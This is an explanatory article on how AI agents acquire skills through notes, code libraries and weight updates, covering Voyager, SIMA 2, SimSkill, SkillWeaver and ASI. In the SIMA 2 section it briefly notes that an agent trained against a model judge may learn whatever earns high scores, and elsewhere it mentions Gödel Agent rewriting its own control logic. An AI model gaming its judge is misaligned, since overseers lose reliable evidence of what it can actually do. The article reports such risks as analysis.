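# How AI agents acquire new skills by acting on the internet and in virtual and physical environments

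## What it means for an agent to acquire a skill

An AI agent is a model, usually a large language model, that takes actions as well as answering questions. The software around the model, called a harness, gives it tools and access to an environment, such as a website, a game, a computer's files or a robot's surroundings. Most of what an agent can do comes from training, which sets the billions of numbers inside the model (its weights). Developers normally leave the weights fixed once people start using the model. Agents can still gain abilities after that point by acting, seeing what happens and keeping what worked, as program code, a written procedure, notes or a further change to the weights. Researchers call what the agent gains a skill, though they use the word for several different things.

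### The agent's loop

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, describes agents as typically just language models "using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) sets out the steps of this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then either requests a tool, for instance to run a command, or gives the user a final answer, which ends the loop. If it requests a tool, the harness carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

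*Fara-1.5* (2026), a paper on training agents that operate a computer by clicks and keystrokes, includes a run in which an agent had to find a hotel room on Orbitz, a travel site it had never used. The run took 16 actions. The agent opened the site, typed the name of a Legoland hotel, picked the matching suggestion, opened the calendar, clicked forward four times to reach October and chose 30 October to 2 November. It then searched, filtered the results, found a "We are sold out" banner on the hotel's card, reported this and stopped.

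The agent handled the site, but it has not yet acquired a skill. Unless it keeps something from the run, it will start from scratch the next time someone asks for a hotel on Orbitz. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), give the example of a coding agent that has fixed one kind of bug a hundred times and approaches the next as if it were new. They define a skill as a reusable module with four parts, S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the policy that turns what the agent sees into actions, T is the condition for stopping, and R is the interface, a name and a set of inputs through which an agent or another skill can call it. For the booking site, C might be "the user wants a room and the page has a date field". The policy would cover opening the calendar, paging to the right month, choosing the nights and searching.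 The skill would stop when results or a sold-out notice appears, and its inputs would be a hotel and two dates.

### Three places to keep a skill

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that work through long tasks, sorts agent memory by whether the information is in the context, in a store outside the model, or in the weights.

The context is the text and images that the model has before it at one moment. Suppose the booking site ignores a typed date until someone opens its calendar. An agent that types first, sees the field stay empty and then tries the calendar has the whole episode in its context, so it can go straight to the calendar if the user asks for a second hotel. This learning takes no extra work, but it rarely outlasts the task. It may be lost even sooner, because every model has a limit on how much it can take in at once. Codex handles the limit by replacing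 a long conversation with a shorter version, which can leave out details. Developers can read most of a context and could paste the text into another model's prompt, but according to Bolin, the shortened version in Codex includes an encrypted item that the user can't read.

An agent can store what it learns outside the model, in a folder of notes, a database or a library of programs. For example, it might write down "open the calendar before typing a date", and weeks later the harness adds that line to the context of a new task. The note lasts until someone deletes it, though it can become outdated when the website changes. People can read and correct it.

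*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest evidence that such notes can hold an ability. The researchers left thirteen copies of an agent on a simulated island for thirty hours each, with no assigned task. Every hour they wiped the agent's context and reset the island, keeping only the agent's own files. They then gave four timed tasks to these agents and to thirteen identical agents with empty notes. Eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two five-block towers in an hour, compared with two of the thirteen new ones. The groups scored about the same on a task that asked for a single tall tower. Since both groups ran on the same weights, the differences had to come from the files. The researchers also searched one agent's notes for a single technique, throwing a rock hard enough to produce extra blocks, and erased every mention of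 it. The agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other three tasks did not change. These deletion tests covered only three selected agents, with five runs per task, but they tie one ability to particular lines of text, which a before-and-after comparison does not.

Another model can read the notes, but they are less certain to help it. *Learning on the Job* (2026) cites work in which a second model did worse with one model's memory than with no memory, because the notes also contained the first model's stylistic shortcuts. The paper also cites two systems whose skills remained useful to other models.

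Developers put a skill into the weights by training the model further. They may have it imitate examples of good runs (supervised fine-tuning) or use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, each attempt earns a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make the actions that led to high reward more likely. The skill is then present in every later task, without having to be looked up, for as long as that version of the model stays in use. Nobody can read the skill directly from the weights, so developers have to test the model's behaviour to find out what it learned. They also cannot normally transfer the change to a model built on a different base model.

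Training a model on something new can also make it lose abilities it already had, which is called catastrophic forgetting. A model trained heavily on travel sites might become worse at arithmetic. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) notes that the loss can extend to reasoning and safety behaviour, and it uses replay to counter this, mixing material from the earlier training into the new. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning across two families of models, while doing as well or better on the new task. They attribute this to reinforcement learning's use of the model's own attempts as training data. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports the same pattern in language models and simulated robots. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that, at least in one small model, reinforcement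 learning preserved more of the model's internal structure but taught the new task more slowly.

Some researchers would reserve the word "learning" for changes of this last kind. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) argues that a stored note changes only the model's input, and that when a situation calls for a new combination of stored skills, the agent still relies on the same frozen model. This is right about the mechanism, and it is a reason to expect notes to help most on tasks that resemble earlier ones. But an agent can still acquire something through notes. The island agent could build six towers with its notes, but built only two when they lacked one technique.

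### Six meanings of "skill"

In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Li (2026) surveyed 124 papers on skill libraries that change over time and found the word "skill" used for six structurally different things. The table applies each to the booking site.

| What "skill" means | On the booking site | Can people read it? | Can another model use it? | How can developers check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executable code | A function that enters the dates and searches | Yes | If it can run the same code | Tests or trial runs |
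| Written lesson | "Open the calendar before typing a date" | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, by later success |
| SKILL.md package | A folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts | Yes | Yes | Tests, a grading model or held-out tasks |
| Trained component | A change to the weights | No | Only with a compatible base model | By probing behaviour |
| Memory trace | The record of an earlier booking | Yes | Yes | Indirectly, by later success |
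| Capability label | A declared role, such as "travel agent" | Yes | Yes | No check available |

The best-known agent whose skills are executable code is Voyager, which plays Minecraft using functions it writes itself. Li treats memory traces and capability labels as borderline cases of skills. A memory trace is a record of what happened, and it becomes a skill only if an agent can use it as a procedure. A capability label names an ability but doesn't give it to the agent.

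The survey also distinguishes skills from tools, whatever their file format. The same date-entry function is a tool if a developer gives it to the agent, but a skill if the agent proposed it, tested it and revises it as the site changes.

### Choosing, trying, judging, keeping

However an agent stores its skills, acquiring one takes four steps. Something has to choose a goal, the agent has to attempt it, something has to judge the result, and the system has to keep or discard what the agent learned. On the booking site, a user's request might set the goal, the agent might try two ways of entering a date, the page would show which one worked, and the harness would save a note about the calendar.

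Systems carry out these steps differently. The island agents chose their own activities, while *TeleTune* (Chen, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) replaced live practice with logs of people using software. A model predicted each person's next action, and its mistakes prompted small edits to a library of written skills. An edited library replaced the old one only if it improved predictions on logs set aside for testing. One accepted skill for list filters was to run the filter, instead of guessing, if the needed value is missing. As the library improved, the agent's live success rate on simple office-software tasks rose from 74.1% to 92.3%, with no change to its weights.

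The last step gets less attention than it should. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a stored record must also shape later behaviour. Li describes a controlled test in which performance dropped sharply once a library passed roughly 64 to 128 skills, because the agent increasingly had to pick the right skill out of many distractors.

### Feedback, and what happens when it is wrong

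What the agent keeps depends on the judging step. Some feedback comes directly from the environment. An error message such as "check-out must be after check-in" is specific and takes no extra work to obtain, and a visible change, such as the calendar turning to October, shows that a click worked. Neither shows that the whole task succeeded. To check that, developers may write a program called a verifier, which inspects the final state. For example, it might check whether a test copy of the site now holds the right reservation. Where no program can check the result, they may use a second model, called a judge, which reads the record of the attempt (its trajectory) and estimates whether the agent succeeded. People also give feedback when they accept a result, correct it or give up.

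Verifiers can be too strict. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared the rule-based checks of several web benchmarks with experts' verdicts and found that the checks passed only 55.9% of the attempts the experts judged successful. One check failed an agent because its answer did not exactly match the string "Acadia National Park".

Judges tend to err in the other direction. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that one widely used judge passed at least 45% of the runs that people had marked as failures, and another passed at least 22%. Their own system, which they call a verifier although a model does the assessing, brought the rate close to zero. It scores how well the agent acted separately from whether the user got what they wanted. This would help in a case like the Orbitz run. If the user had asked for a reservation, the agent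 could have made every click correctly and the user would still have no room. A system that learned from the outcome alone might then discard a procedure that works.

The opposite mistake, keeping a procedure that does not work, is worse because later tasks reuse it. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reflection*, call one version the Self-Confirmation Trap. In their example, an agent tries to pay for a reservation change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid, and the payment fails. The agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and retry, so its guidance now includes the forbidden payment. The researchers had people examine lessons from retail customer-service tasks on which at least one run had failed. When an agent reflected only on its own run, 22% of the stored lessons contained this kind of error. The rate was 5% when two different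 models attempted each task, a third drew lessons from comparing their runs, and both of the original models had to approve each lesson. However, in a separate test, this stricter filter also rejected 18% of the correct lessons.

Stored errors can also compound. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) studied a driving agent that drew on records of its own past runs. When the agent saved every run, it fell further and further behind a version whose memory contained no errors. When it was strict about which runs to save, it started slowly but after about 2,000 runs overtook a version that used a fixed set of correct examples.

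A wrong lesson stored in a text file can be found and deleted. One of the island agents had falsely recorded that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. When Cloos and colleagues erased this belief, the agent built taller towers. A bad habit stored in a model's weights can't be deleted this way and takes more training to correct.

### Where this meets self-improvement

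An agent that saves a note about a booking site's calendar has learned something about one environment, but its model and the process that produced the model are unchanged. This differs from AI self-improvement in the usual sense, in which a system changes its own weights, code or training method to become more capable in general.

The literature often groups saved lessons and retrained models under one heading. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) define a self-evolving agent as one that modifies its parameters, context, tools or architecture based on its own experience, with the explicit aim of doing better in future. They also require that the change persist and that the system have some way to explore on its own. Both a saved lesson and a retrained model can meet this definition. That is reasonable for a survey of methods, but the difference matters for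 forecasting, because a saved lesson helps only the agents that retrieve it, while a better training method can improve every later model.

The two overlap when experience in an environment changes the system itself. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* includes WebRL and Gödel Agent as examples. WebRL turns a model's failed attempts on websites into new training tasks and then updates the model's weights, so the model learns to use websites by changing itself. Gödel Agent modifies its own implementation, including the logic that controls how it acts.

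## Voyager and SIMA 2: learning to act in virtual worlds

Voyager plays the video game Minecraft by writing small programs and saving the ones that work. Minecraft puts the player in a landscape made of blocks, with no set goal or storyline. Players can advance through a technology tree, using wooden tools to mine stone, stone tools to mine iron, and iron tools to mine diamond. In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built the agent around OpenAI's GPT-4 and never changed the model's weights, so its library of JavaScript functions held all the skills it acquired. SkillWeaver later applied a similar idea to websites.

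### How Voyager picks a task

GPT-4, rather than a person, chooses Voyager's tasks. The harness gives GPT-4 the goal of discovering as many diverse things as possible, along with a text description of the agent's situation: its inventory, the blocks and creatures nearby, its health and hunger, and the tasks it has completed or failed so far. GPT-4 responds with one short task, such as obtaining a wood log. Wang and colleagues call this an automatic curriculum, a sequence of tasks that adapts to the learner. The harness also instructs GPT-4 to choose tasks that are new but within the agent's reach. For example, an agent that starts in a desert should learn to collect sand and cactus before it looks for iron.

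A cheaper model, GPT-3.5, adds background by generating questions, such as which ores a player can find in a sparse jungle, and answering them with the help of a Minecraft wiki. To keep the early tasks simple, the harness adds the type of terrain to the prompt only after ten completed tasks, and health and hunger only after fifteen.

The instructions also forbid tasks whose completion can't be confirmed from the text description, such as placing four torches or digging a hole of a given shape. Voyager can't see the screen, so it never practises building on its own. It can therefore acquire only skills that the judging step can check.

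### From an error message to a stored function

Wang and colleagues print part of a run in which the agent has to craft a stone shovel. GPT-4 writes a function out of ready-made commands such as `mineBlock` and `craftItem`, and the harness runs it in the game. The first version fails because the agent needs two more planks to make sticks and two more sticks to make the shovel. The harness puts the failed code and the game log's messages about these shortages into the next prompt. GPT-4 then writes a new version that counts the planks first. If there are fewer than two, the function mines an acacia log and cuts it into planks. It then makes the sticks and the shovel.

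Some errors come from the JavaScript interpreter instead of the game. In another run, GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", which Minecraft does not have. The program stopped with an error message that included the missing item and the line of code, and GPT-4 changed the item to a wooden axe.

A program can also run without errors but fail to complete the task, so a second instance of GPT-4 acts as a critic. It is given the task and the agent's state after the run, judges whether the agent succeeded, and suggests a fix if it did not. Its instructions include an example in which the agent should have crafted a wooden pickaxe but finished with a crafting table, six planks and four sticks. The correct response is to mark the task as failed and suggest using three of the planks and two of the sticks to craft the pickaxe. For the shovel, the critic only has to check that there is one in the inventory.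 If the task is still incomplete after four rounds of code, Voyager lists it as failed and moves on, though the curriculum can propose it again later.

When the critic accepts a run, Voyager saves the function. GPT-3.5 writes a short description of what the code does, and another model turns the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For the next task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for how to do it. Voyager embeds this suggestion together with the latest feedback from the game, then copies the five functions whose descriptions have the closest embeddings into GPT-4's prompt. In a test on 309 samples, the relevant skill was among the five 96.5% of the time and ranked first 80.2% of the time.

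GPT-4 can then build complicated skills from simple ones by calling old functions inside new ones. The stored function for smelting iron calls another that crafts a furnace if the agent has none, and the fishing function calls one that makes a rod. But the functions also keep details of the tasks GPT-4 wrote them for. `catchFiveFishSafely` catches five fish, however many the agent needs. A function for mining deepslate, a stone found far underground, equips an iron pickaxe without checking that the agent has one, although GPT-4's instructions required such checks. The critic looks at a single run, so it can't detect a fault that would appear only in different circumstances.

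### Results from three runs

In three runs, each with 160 rounds of prompting the model for code, Voyager collected 63, 58 and 67 different kinds of item. AutoGPT, a program that has GPT-4 split a goal into subgoals and work through them, collected 11, 22 and 25. Two other agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion, never collected more than five. Wang and colleagues had to adapt all three from text tasks, since no language-model agent worked in Minecraft without changes, and told them only to explore and gather as many items as possible.

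The table gives the average number of iterations each system needed to reach each level of the technology tree, with the number of successful runs in brackets.

| | Wooden tool | Stone tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 92 (3 of 3) | 94 (3 of 3) | 135 (3 of 3) | None (0 of 3) |
| Voyager without its library | 7 (3 of 3) | 9 (3 of 3) | 29 (3 of 3) | None (0 of 3) |
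| Voyager | 6 (3 of 3) | 11 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 102 (1 of 3) |

The paper's headline figure, that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT, comes from the first column, where AutoGPT's three runs varied so much (92 ± 72) that the exact multiple means little. The table also shows less benefit from the skill library than its fame suggests. Without the library, Voyager did about as well up to stone tools and somewhat worse at iron. Only the full system reached diamond, but the difference between one success in three runs and none in three could easily be luck.

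A better test of the library is whether it helps the agent in a new world. Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, placed the agent in a newly generated world and gave it four tasks it had not done before, with a limit of 50 iterations.

| | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | None (0 of 3) | None (0 of 3) | None (0 of 3) | None (0 of 3) |
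| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) | None (0 of 3) | 30 (2 of 3) |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) |
| Voyager | 19 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) | 21 (3 of 3) | 18 (3 of 3) |

Voyager solved eleven of the twelve attempts without the library and all twelve with it. The library mostly saved time, cutting the number of iterations by between about a fifth and a half. It made a bigger difference to AutoGPT, which went from no successes to four when given functions that a different agent had written. The skills therefore transferred between harnesses, but both ran on GPT-4, so we can't tell whether a different model could have used the same code.

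Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time. When they replaced the curriculum with randomly chosen items, the number of discoveries fell by 93%, because many tasks came up before the agent could do them. Removing the critic reduced discoveries by 73%. Without the library, Voyager kept finding new items for a while and then levelled off. When GPT-3.5 wrote the code in place of GPT-4, the agent found less than a fifth as many items. These results suggest that much of the progress readers tend to credit to the library came from a sensible order of tasks, a working check on success and a capable model.

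### What Voyager did not have to learn

Wang and colleagues describe an agent that learns continually without human intervention and solves new tasks "from scratch". There are good reasons to discount these claims.

GPT-4 was trained on internet text, which includes many guides to Minecraft, and Voyager's curriculum deliberately draws on that knowledge. Wang and colleagues note that the wiki was optional because GPT-3.5 already had a good understanding of the game's mechanics. Voyager did not need to discover by experiment that iron ore goes into a furnace, but acting in the game helped it correct mistakes. GPT-4 sometimes proposed a copper sword, which the game does not contain, tried to burn cobblestone as fuel, or called commands that the harness did not offer, and the resulting failures showed what needed fixing. The skill library therefore holds mostly familiar knowledge turned into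 working code. This is useful, since general knowledge of Minecraft is not enough to craft a shovel, but it is very different from working out how an unknown world operates, which the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 test more directly.

The other reason is the programming interface. Voyager controls its character through Mineflayer, a set of commands for Minecraft bots. A single call to `mineBlock` looks for blocks of the named type within 32 blocks of the agent, goes to them and collects them. A human player has to recognise the block, steer towards it and aim. If Voyager's character dies, the harness revives it nearby with its inventory intact. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this help, and they declined to compare Voyager with agents that play from the screen with a keyboard and mouse because they considered the comparison unfair.

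*VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) filled part of this gap by adding screenshots, using OpenAI's later model GPT-4o, and encouraging the agent to build. The agent tried to build a pole, a wall, stairs, a portal and a pyramid, ten times each. It succeeded in 12 of 25 attempts on flat ground and 6 of 25 on natural terrain, where it often failed to find a level spot. The critic passed 20 attempts, but two of these, both pyramids, had failed. In open-ended play, such a mistake would add a broken function to the library.

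They also ran the original, text-only Voyager on GPT-4o, and it got slower. The agent needed 11 iterations for a wooden pickaxe instead of 6, and 19 for a stone one instead of 11. It reached iron within the 30-iteration limit in two of the three runs. This is weak evidence about GPT-4o because there were so few runs and the prompts had been tuned to the older model. It suggests that a harness built around one model may not suit a newer one.

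### SimSkill: the same design with newer models

*SimSkill* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests that dependence more carefully in traffic engineering. It applies Voyager's method of exploration to SUMO, an open-source program that engineers use to simulate roads, signals and public transport. One agent looks for gaps in the library and proposes a task, another writes and runs the simulation, and a critic examines the result. The agent writing the simulation can repair its scripts up to five times per attempt, and the critic can send the whole design back for another attempt, up to three in total.

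SimSkill stores its skills as folders of written instructions, often with scripts attached, and also keeps linked pages of facts about the SUMO simulator. These pages let it learn from failures, which Voyager's library could not record. In one episode, the agent tried to simulate a bike-sharing scheme and concluded that SUMO could not limit the number of bicycles, but the critic showed that it could. The agent tried twice more, citing other limitations, and the critic rejected both attempts. SimSkill saved no skill from this episode, but it wrote a page on what SUMO can and cannot do for shared bicycles.

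The critic also caught subtler faults. For example, an agent comparing traffic-signal controllers had set the minimum green light to 8 seconds, an arbitrary choice that determined the result. The program ran normally, so no error message would have revealed the problem.

The library grew from 5 skills and 10 pages to 150 skills and 153 pages over about 80 hours of unattended work, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as the model. Liu and colleagues then froze the library and gave it to three other models, which each attempted two sets of 40 new tasks. For comparison, each model also attempted the same tasks in plain Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, without the library or the critic.

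Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max gained the most, going from 13 to 23 solved tasks on the first set, an increase of 25 percentage points. On the harder second set, it solved only two tasks even with help. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rose from 34 to 38 on the first set and from 19 to 27 on the second. GLM-5.2 did not improve, solving one task fewer on the first set and the same number on the second. Liu and colleagues suggest that models differ in how reliably they follow long instructions, hand work to other agents and act on what they retrieve, but did not test these explanations separately.

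Part of Qwen3.7-Max's gain came from the loop itself. With the critic and retries but an empty library, it solved 16 of the first 40 tasks. Adding the pages of facts raised that to 19, adding the skills instead raised it to 20, and adding both raised it to 23. The stored experience therefore accounts for seven of the ten extra tasks, or 17.5 percentage points. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the loop alone added nothing, and all four extra tasks came from the library.

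Most of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's gains on the second set came from the hardest tasks, where its score rose from 10 to 16 out of 20. This is evidence against the idea that the library helps only when a new task closely resembles an old one. However, the library raised the median cost of a task on the first set from $0.49 to $0.78 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from $1.03 to $1.84 for Qwen3.7-Max. For GLM-5.2, it cut the median cost by about 31% and the time by about half, so even that model benefited.

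Calling this learning from experience is complicated because Claude Opus 5 did most of the exploring, and the models that benefited read its conclusions. The experiment showed that one model's practice can help another, but it did not measure how much Claude Opus 5 improved from its own practice. Claude Opus 5 also judged the final results, though it did so in a fresh session and reran the simulations. A second judge, GLM-5.2, scored the harder set for the other two models and also gave higher average marks to the runs with the library.

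### SIMA 2 plays from the screen

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 receives video of the game and responds with key presses and mouse movements, as a person would. It doesn't use a programming interface or get hidden information about the state of the game. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called playing in real time from vision alone "hard mode" in NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

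In *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) tested Google's general-purpose Gemini models on its game tasks. The small Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%, despite considerable work on the prompts. These models were trained on plenty of text about games, so their low scores give some idea of how much Voyager relied on Mineflayer.

SIMA 2 is a Gemini Flash-Lite model whose weights the developers updated in stages. They first trained it to imitate recordings of people playing. In some recordings, one person gave instructions while another played, so each instruction came before the actions it caused. The developers used Gemini Pro to add written reasoning and dialogue to a small selection of good examples. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program could check the outcome, for instance by reading a message on the screen. The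 training took place in three research environments and seven commercial games. In these, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to experienced human players, though it remained weak at combat.

The team then tested SIMA 2 in games kept out of its training. In Minecraft, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for its predecessor. The objection about prior reading applies to Minecraft too, so the team also used ASKA, a much less widely discussed Viking survival game released in June 2024. SIMA 2 could immediately do several things there, such as finding a campfire, but it failed at many others. People new to these games succeeded on their first attempt at about 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks. The SIMA Team warns against drawing strong conclusions from this comparison, because people failed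 mostly by running out of time, whereas the agent failed by exploring badly.

### Training on its own attempts

Up to this point, SIMA 2 had learned mainly from people. In ASKA, the team let it practise without them. One Gemini model sets a task that seems achievable from the current state of the game. SIMA 2 attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, using a rubric that covers both completing the task and avoiding pointless actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The team adjusted the rubric until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings.

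These roles closely match Voyager's curriculum, acting agent and critic. SIMA 2 keeps its scored attempts as training data instead of saving functions as Voyager does. The developers train the model on these attempts, and the updated model goes back into the game to produce the next batch. The SIMA Team does not specify the exact method or what happens to the low-scoring attempts, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

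To test whether practice worked, the team first used a fixed list of tasks in the game ASKA, such as gathering berries, opening a workshop menu and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially passed fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice and training, it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for at least several hours.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the Gemini model that scored the test had also provided the scores used to train the agent, and an agent trained against a judge may learn whatever earns high scores from that judge. Rosset and colleagues found that judges of computer-using agents passed many failed runs, and nothing suggests that judges of video games avoid this error. The team's other test is more convincing because its result, a finished shelter, does not depend on a scoring rubric.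 Gemini chose the practice tasks, favoring skills that help a player advance. It kept returning to weak spots such as ASKA's unusual crafting menu, which SIMA 2 eventually learned to use. A person then directed the trained agent through the opening of the game, where it got much further than the untrained version and built a shelter within an hour.

### Practising in generated worlds

The supply of commercial games for agents to practise in is limited, and using them requires a licence. Genie 3, another Google DeepMind model, can generate more places to practise from a description or an opening image, without anyone programming them beforehand. Each generated world responds to the keyboard and mouse as the agent moves around in it.

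The SIMA Team had SIMA 2 practise in generated city scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and used generated natural scenes only for testing. Scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the nature tasks, such as walking to a red mushroom. So the practice taught the agent something about finding things in realistic surroundings, beyond the layout of particular streets.

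The evidence is still thin, because nearly all the tasks involved getting to an object and a Gemini model again did the scoring. That model is harder to replace here than in an ordinary game, since a generated world has no inventory or internal record that a program could check. But if the approach also works for more complicated tasks, the number of training environments would no longer be much of a constraint. According to Google DeepMind (2025), an agent's experience can also be used to train the next version of SIMA.

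Changing the weights also has drawbacks that a library of functions does not. After its main training but before it practised in ASKA, SIMA 2 scored lower than the original Gemini model by 8.4% on a coding test, 15.4% on competition mathematics and 19.5% on graduate-level science questions, in relative terms. The loss of about a fifth of the science score is more than the "minor regression" the SIMA Team calls it, and it happened even though the team mixed Gemini's ordinary training material in with the gameplay to prevent it. The team does not report whether practising in ASKA then made the agent any worse at the games it already played. To react quickly, SIMA 2 also keeps only a short stretch of recent play in its context, so it soon loses what it finds out during a session.

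## SkillWeaver: practising on a website and keeping what works

SkillWeaver is an agent that explores a website before users give it tasks there. It sets itself small tasks, turns the ones it completes into Python functions, and uses those functions to handle later requests. *SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) follows the same general plan as Voyager and keeps the model's weights fixed, whereas OpenWebRL trains a model on live websites. Learning skills this way is harder on websites than in Minecraft because websites have no inventory to confirm that a task is done, and their owners keep redesigning them.

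Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4o. Agent Skill Induction (ASI), a rival method from the same month, April 2025, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers have since replaced both models, so the scores are out of date. The methods still matter because much of the 2026 work on web skills builds on them or competes with them.

### How a practice run becomes a function

SkillWeaver first asks GPT-4o to propose a task to practise that the existing functions don't cover. The model gets a screenshot of the page, the site's name and address, and the page's accessibility tree, which is a text outline of its buttons, links and fields. It might propose filling in a form, reaching some part of the site, or collecting data such as every review of a product. Zheng and colleagues asked for tasks short enough to fit in one function, since the model makes fewer mistakes when there are fewer steps.

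One such task on Drugs.com was to identify a pill using the site's pill identifier. The agent practises by clicking and typing until a judge, also a language model, rates the attempt a success. The judge receives the task, the actions with their screenshots, and any error messages. GPT-4o then reads a text version of the successful attempt and writes a function that repeats it for other inputs. A program scans the code for common mistakes, and if it finds any, GPT-4o rewrites the function.

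The resulting function, `identify_pill`, takes the characters stamped on a pill and, optionally, its colour and shape. It opens the right page, clicks "Agree and Continue", types the characters, selects the colour and shape, and clicks the search button.

SkillWeaver also tests its functions on the site and repairs them. GPT-4o makes up any inputs they need. `identify_pill` at first failed on its last step because several elements on the page matched "Search" and the browser-control software requires a single match. The repaired version describes the button more precisely. A log inside the function records the problem, the fix and a later run that successfully submitted the form for a white oval pill marked "93 5510", but not whether the site identified the pill correctly.

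Later functions can call earlier ones. For example, SkillWeaver wrote a function that calls an earlier one to close a pop-up before applying several search filters.

### What the practice was worth in 2025

The agent practised on each website for 160 iterations, each of which was either one attempt at a proposed skill or one test of an existing function. Zheng and colleagues then tested the agent on WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, the shop's administration pages, a forum, a code-hosting site and a map. Programs check the results. They also tested the agent on 57 tasks on four live websites, covering drugs, flights, cooking and cars, and judged those results by hand.

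| | Without functions | With functions | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on WebArena | 22.6% | 29.8% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini on WebArena | 9.2% | 14.1% | 53% |
| GPT-4o on four live sites | 40.2% | 56.2% | 40% |

The relative gains in the table are calculated from the success rates beside them, because the paper reports the gains inconsistently. For GPT-4o on WebArena, the abstract gives 31.8%, which matches the success rates to within rounding, but the results section gives 39.8%, which is the figure for live sites. For GPT-4o-mini, the paper gives both 54.3% and 45%, and neither quite matches the success rates.

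Relative gains also look large when the starting point is low. GPT-4o gained 7.2 percentage points on WebArena. On the live sites, the percentages correspond to about 23 successes before practice and 32 after, and five of the nine additional successes were on the drugs site. The agent did not improve on the car site. In four of the nine tasks there, the functions brought it to the right page, but it then failed at final steps that required interpreting the page.

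GPT-4o-mini closed just over a third of the performance gap with GPT-4o by using functions that GPT-4o had written, without any practice of its own. So a cheaper model can benefit from a stronger one's practice, but it has to choose the right function and supply sensible inputs. Even GPT-4o made mistakes in both. When asked to save a hamburger recipe, it failed to use a function that searches recipes by cuisine. In another task it chose the right function but searched for "chocolate chip, -nuts", which returned nothing.

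SteP, an agent that uses workflows written by experts, still did better than SkillWeaver overall on WebArena, scoring 33.0%, although SkillWeaver beat it on the map and the administration pages.

### The same functions with newer models

The evidence is mixed on whether such a library helps a more capable model. *Beyond Domains* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that SkillWeaver raised GPT-4.1's score on WebArena from 38.5% to 43.6%. In *WEBXSKILL*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) loaded SkillWeaver's functions into their own harness, the software around the model, and ran GPT-5 on 154 WebArena tasks. GPT-5 scored 59.7% both with and without the functions. In SkillWeaver's original harness, the model scored only 37.4%, so an old harness can lower a new model's score by far more than a skill library raises it.

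The most likely explanation is that GPT-5 could already do what the functions do. On average they contain only 1.6 actions that change a page, and more than 60% of them only retrieve information. *WEBXSKILL* describes a different library that averages 3.8 such actions per skill and raised GPT-5's score to 69.5%. A model had extracted these skills from another agent's attempts at invented tasks on the same sites, and the harness offered only the skills that suited the current page.

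Stronger models can therefore still gain from stored skills, but only if the skills function and save them real work. When the researchers stored skills without running each one and discarding those that failed, GPT-5 scored 55.2%, worse than with no skills.

### ASI learns while it serves requests

SkillWeaver practises on tasks it makes up, which users may never ask for. *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI, an agent with no practice period. ASI starts with an empty skill library and handles requests as they come in. Nobody tells it whether it succeeded, so a model judges every attempt, and ASI tries to learn only from those the judge accepts.

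In one example from the paper, an agent handled a request on a shop's administration pages. It clicked "Marketing" and "All Reviews", typed "satisfied" into a search box, clicked "Search", and told the user the answer was 2. ASI deletes any steps that caused errors and shortens the agent's reasoning to one sentence per step. The model then writes functions from what remains. Here it turned the first two clicks into `open_marketing_reviews` and the search into `search_reviews`, which accepts any search term.

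To test the functions, ASI takes the record of the attempt and replaces the actions they cover with calls to them. It also cuts everything after the last function call, including the answer. If the answer stayed in, the rerun would end with the correct "2" even if both functions did nothing. ASI then runs the shortened record on the site, and the agent has to finish the task from there.

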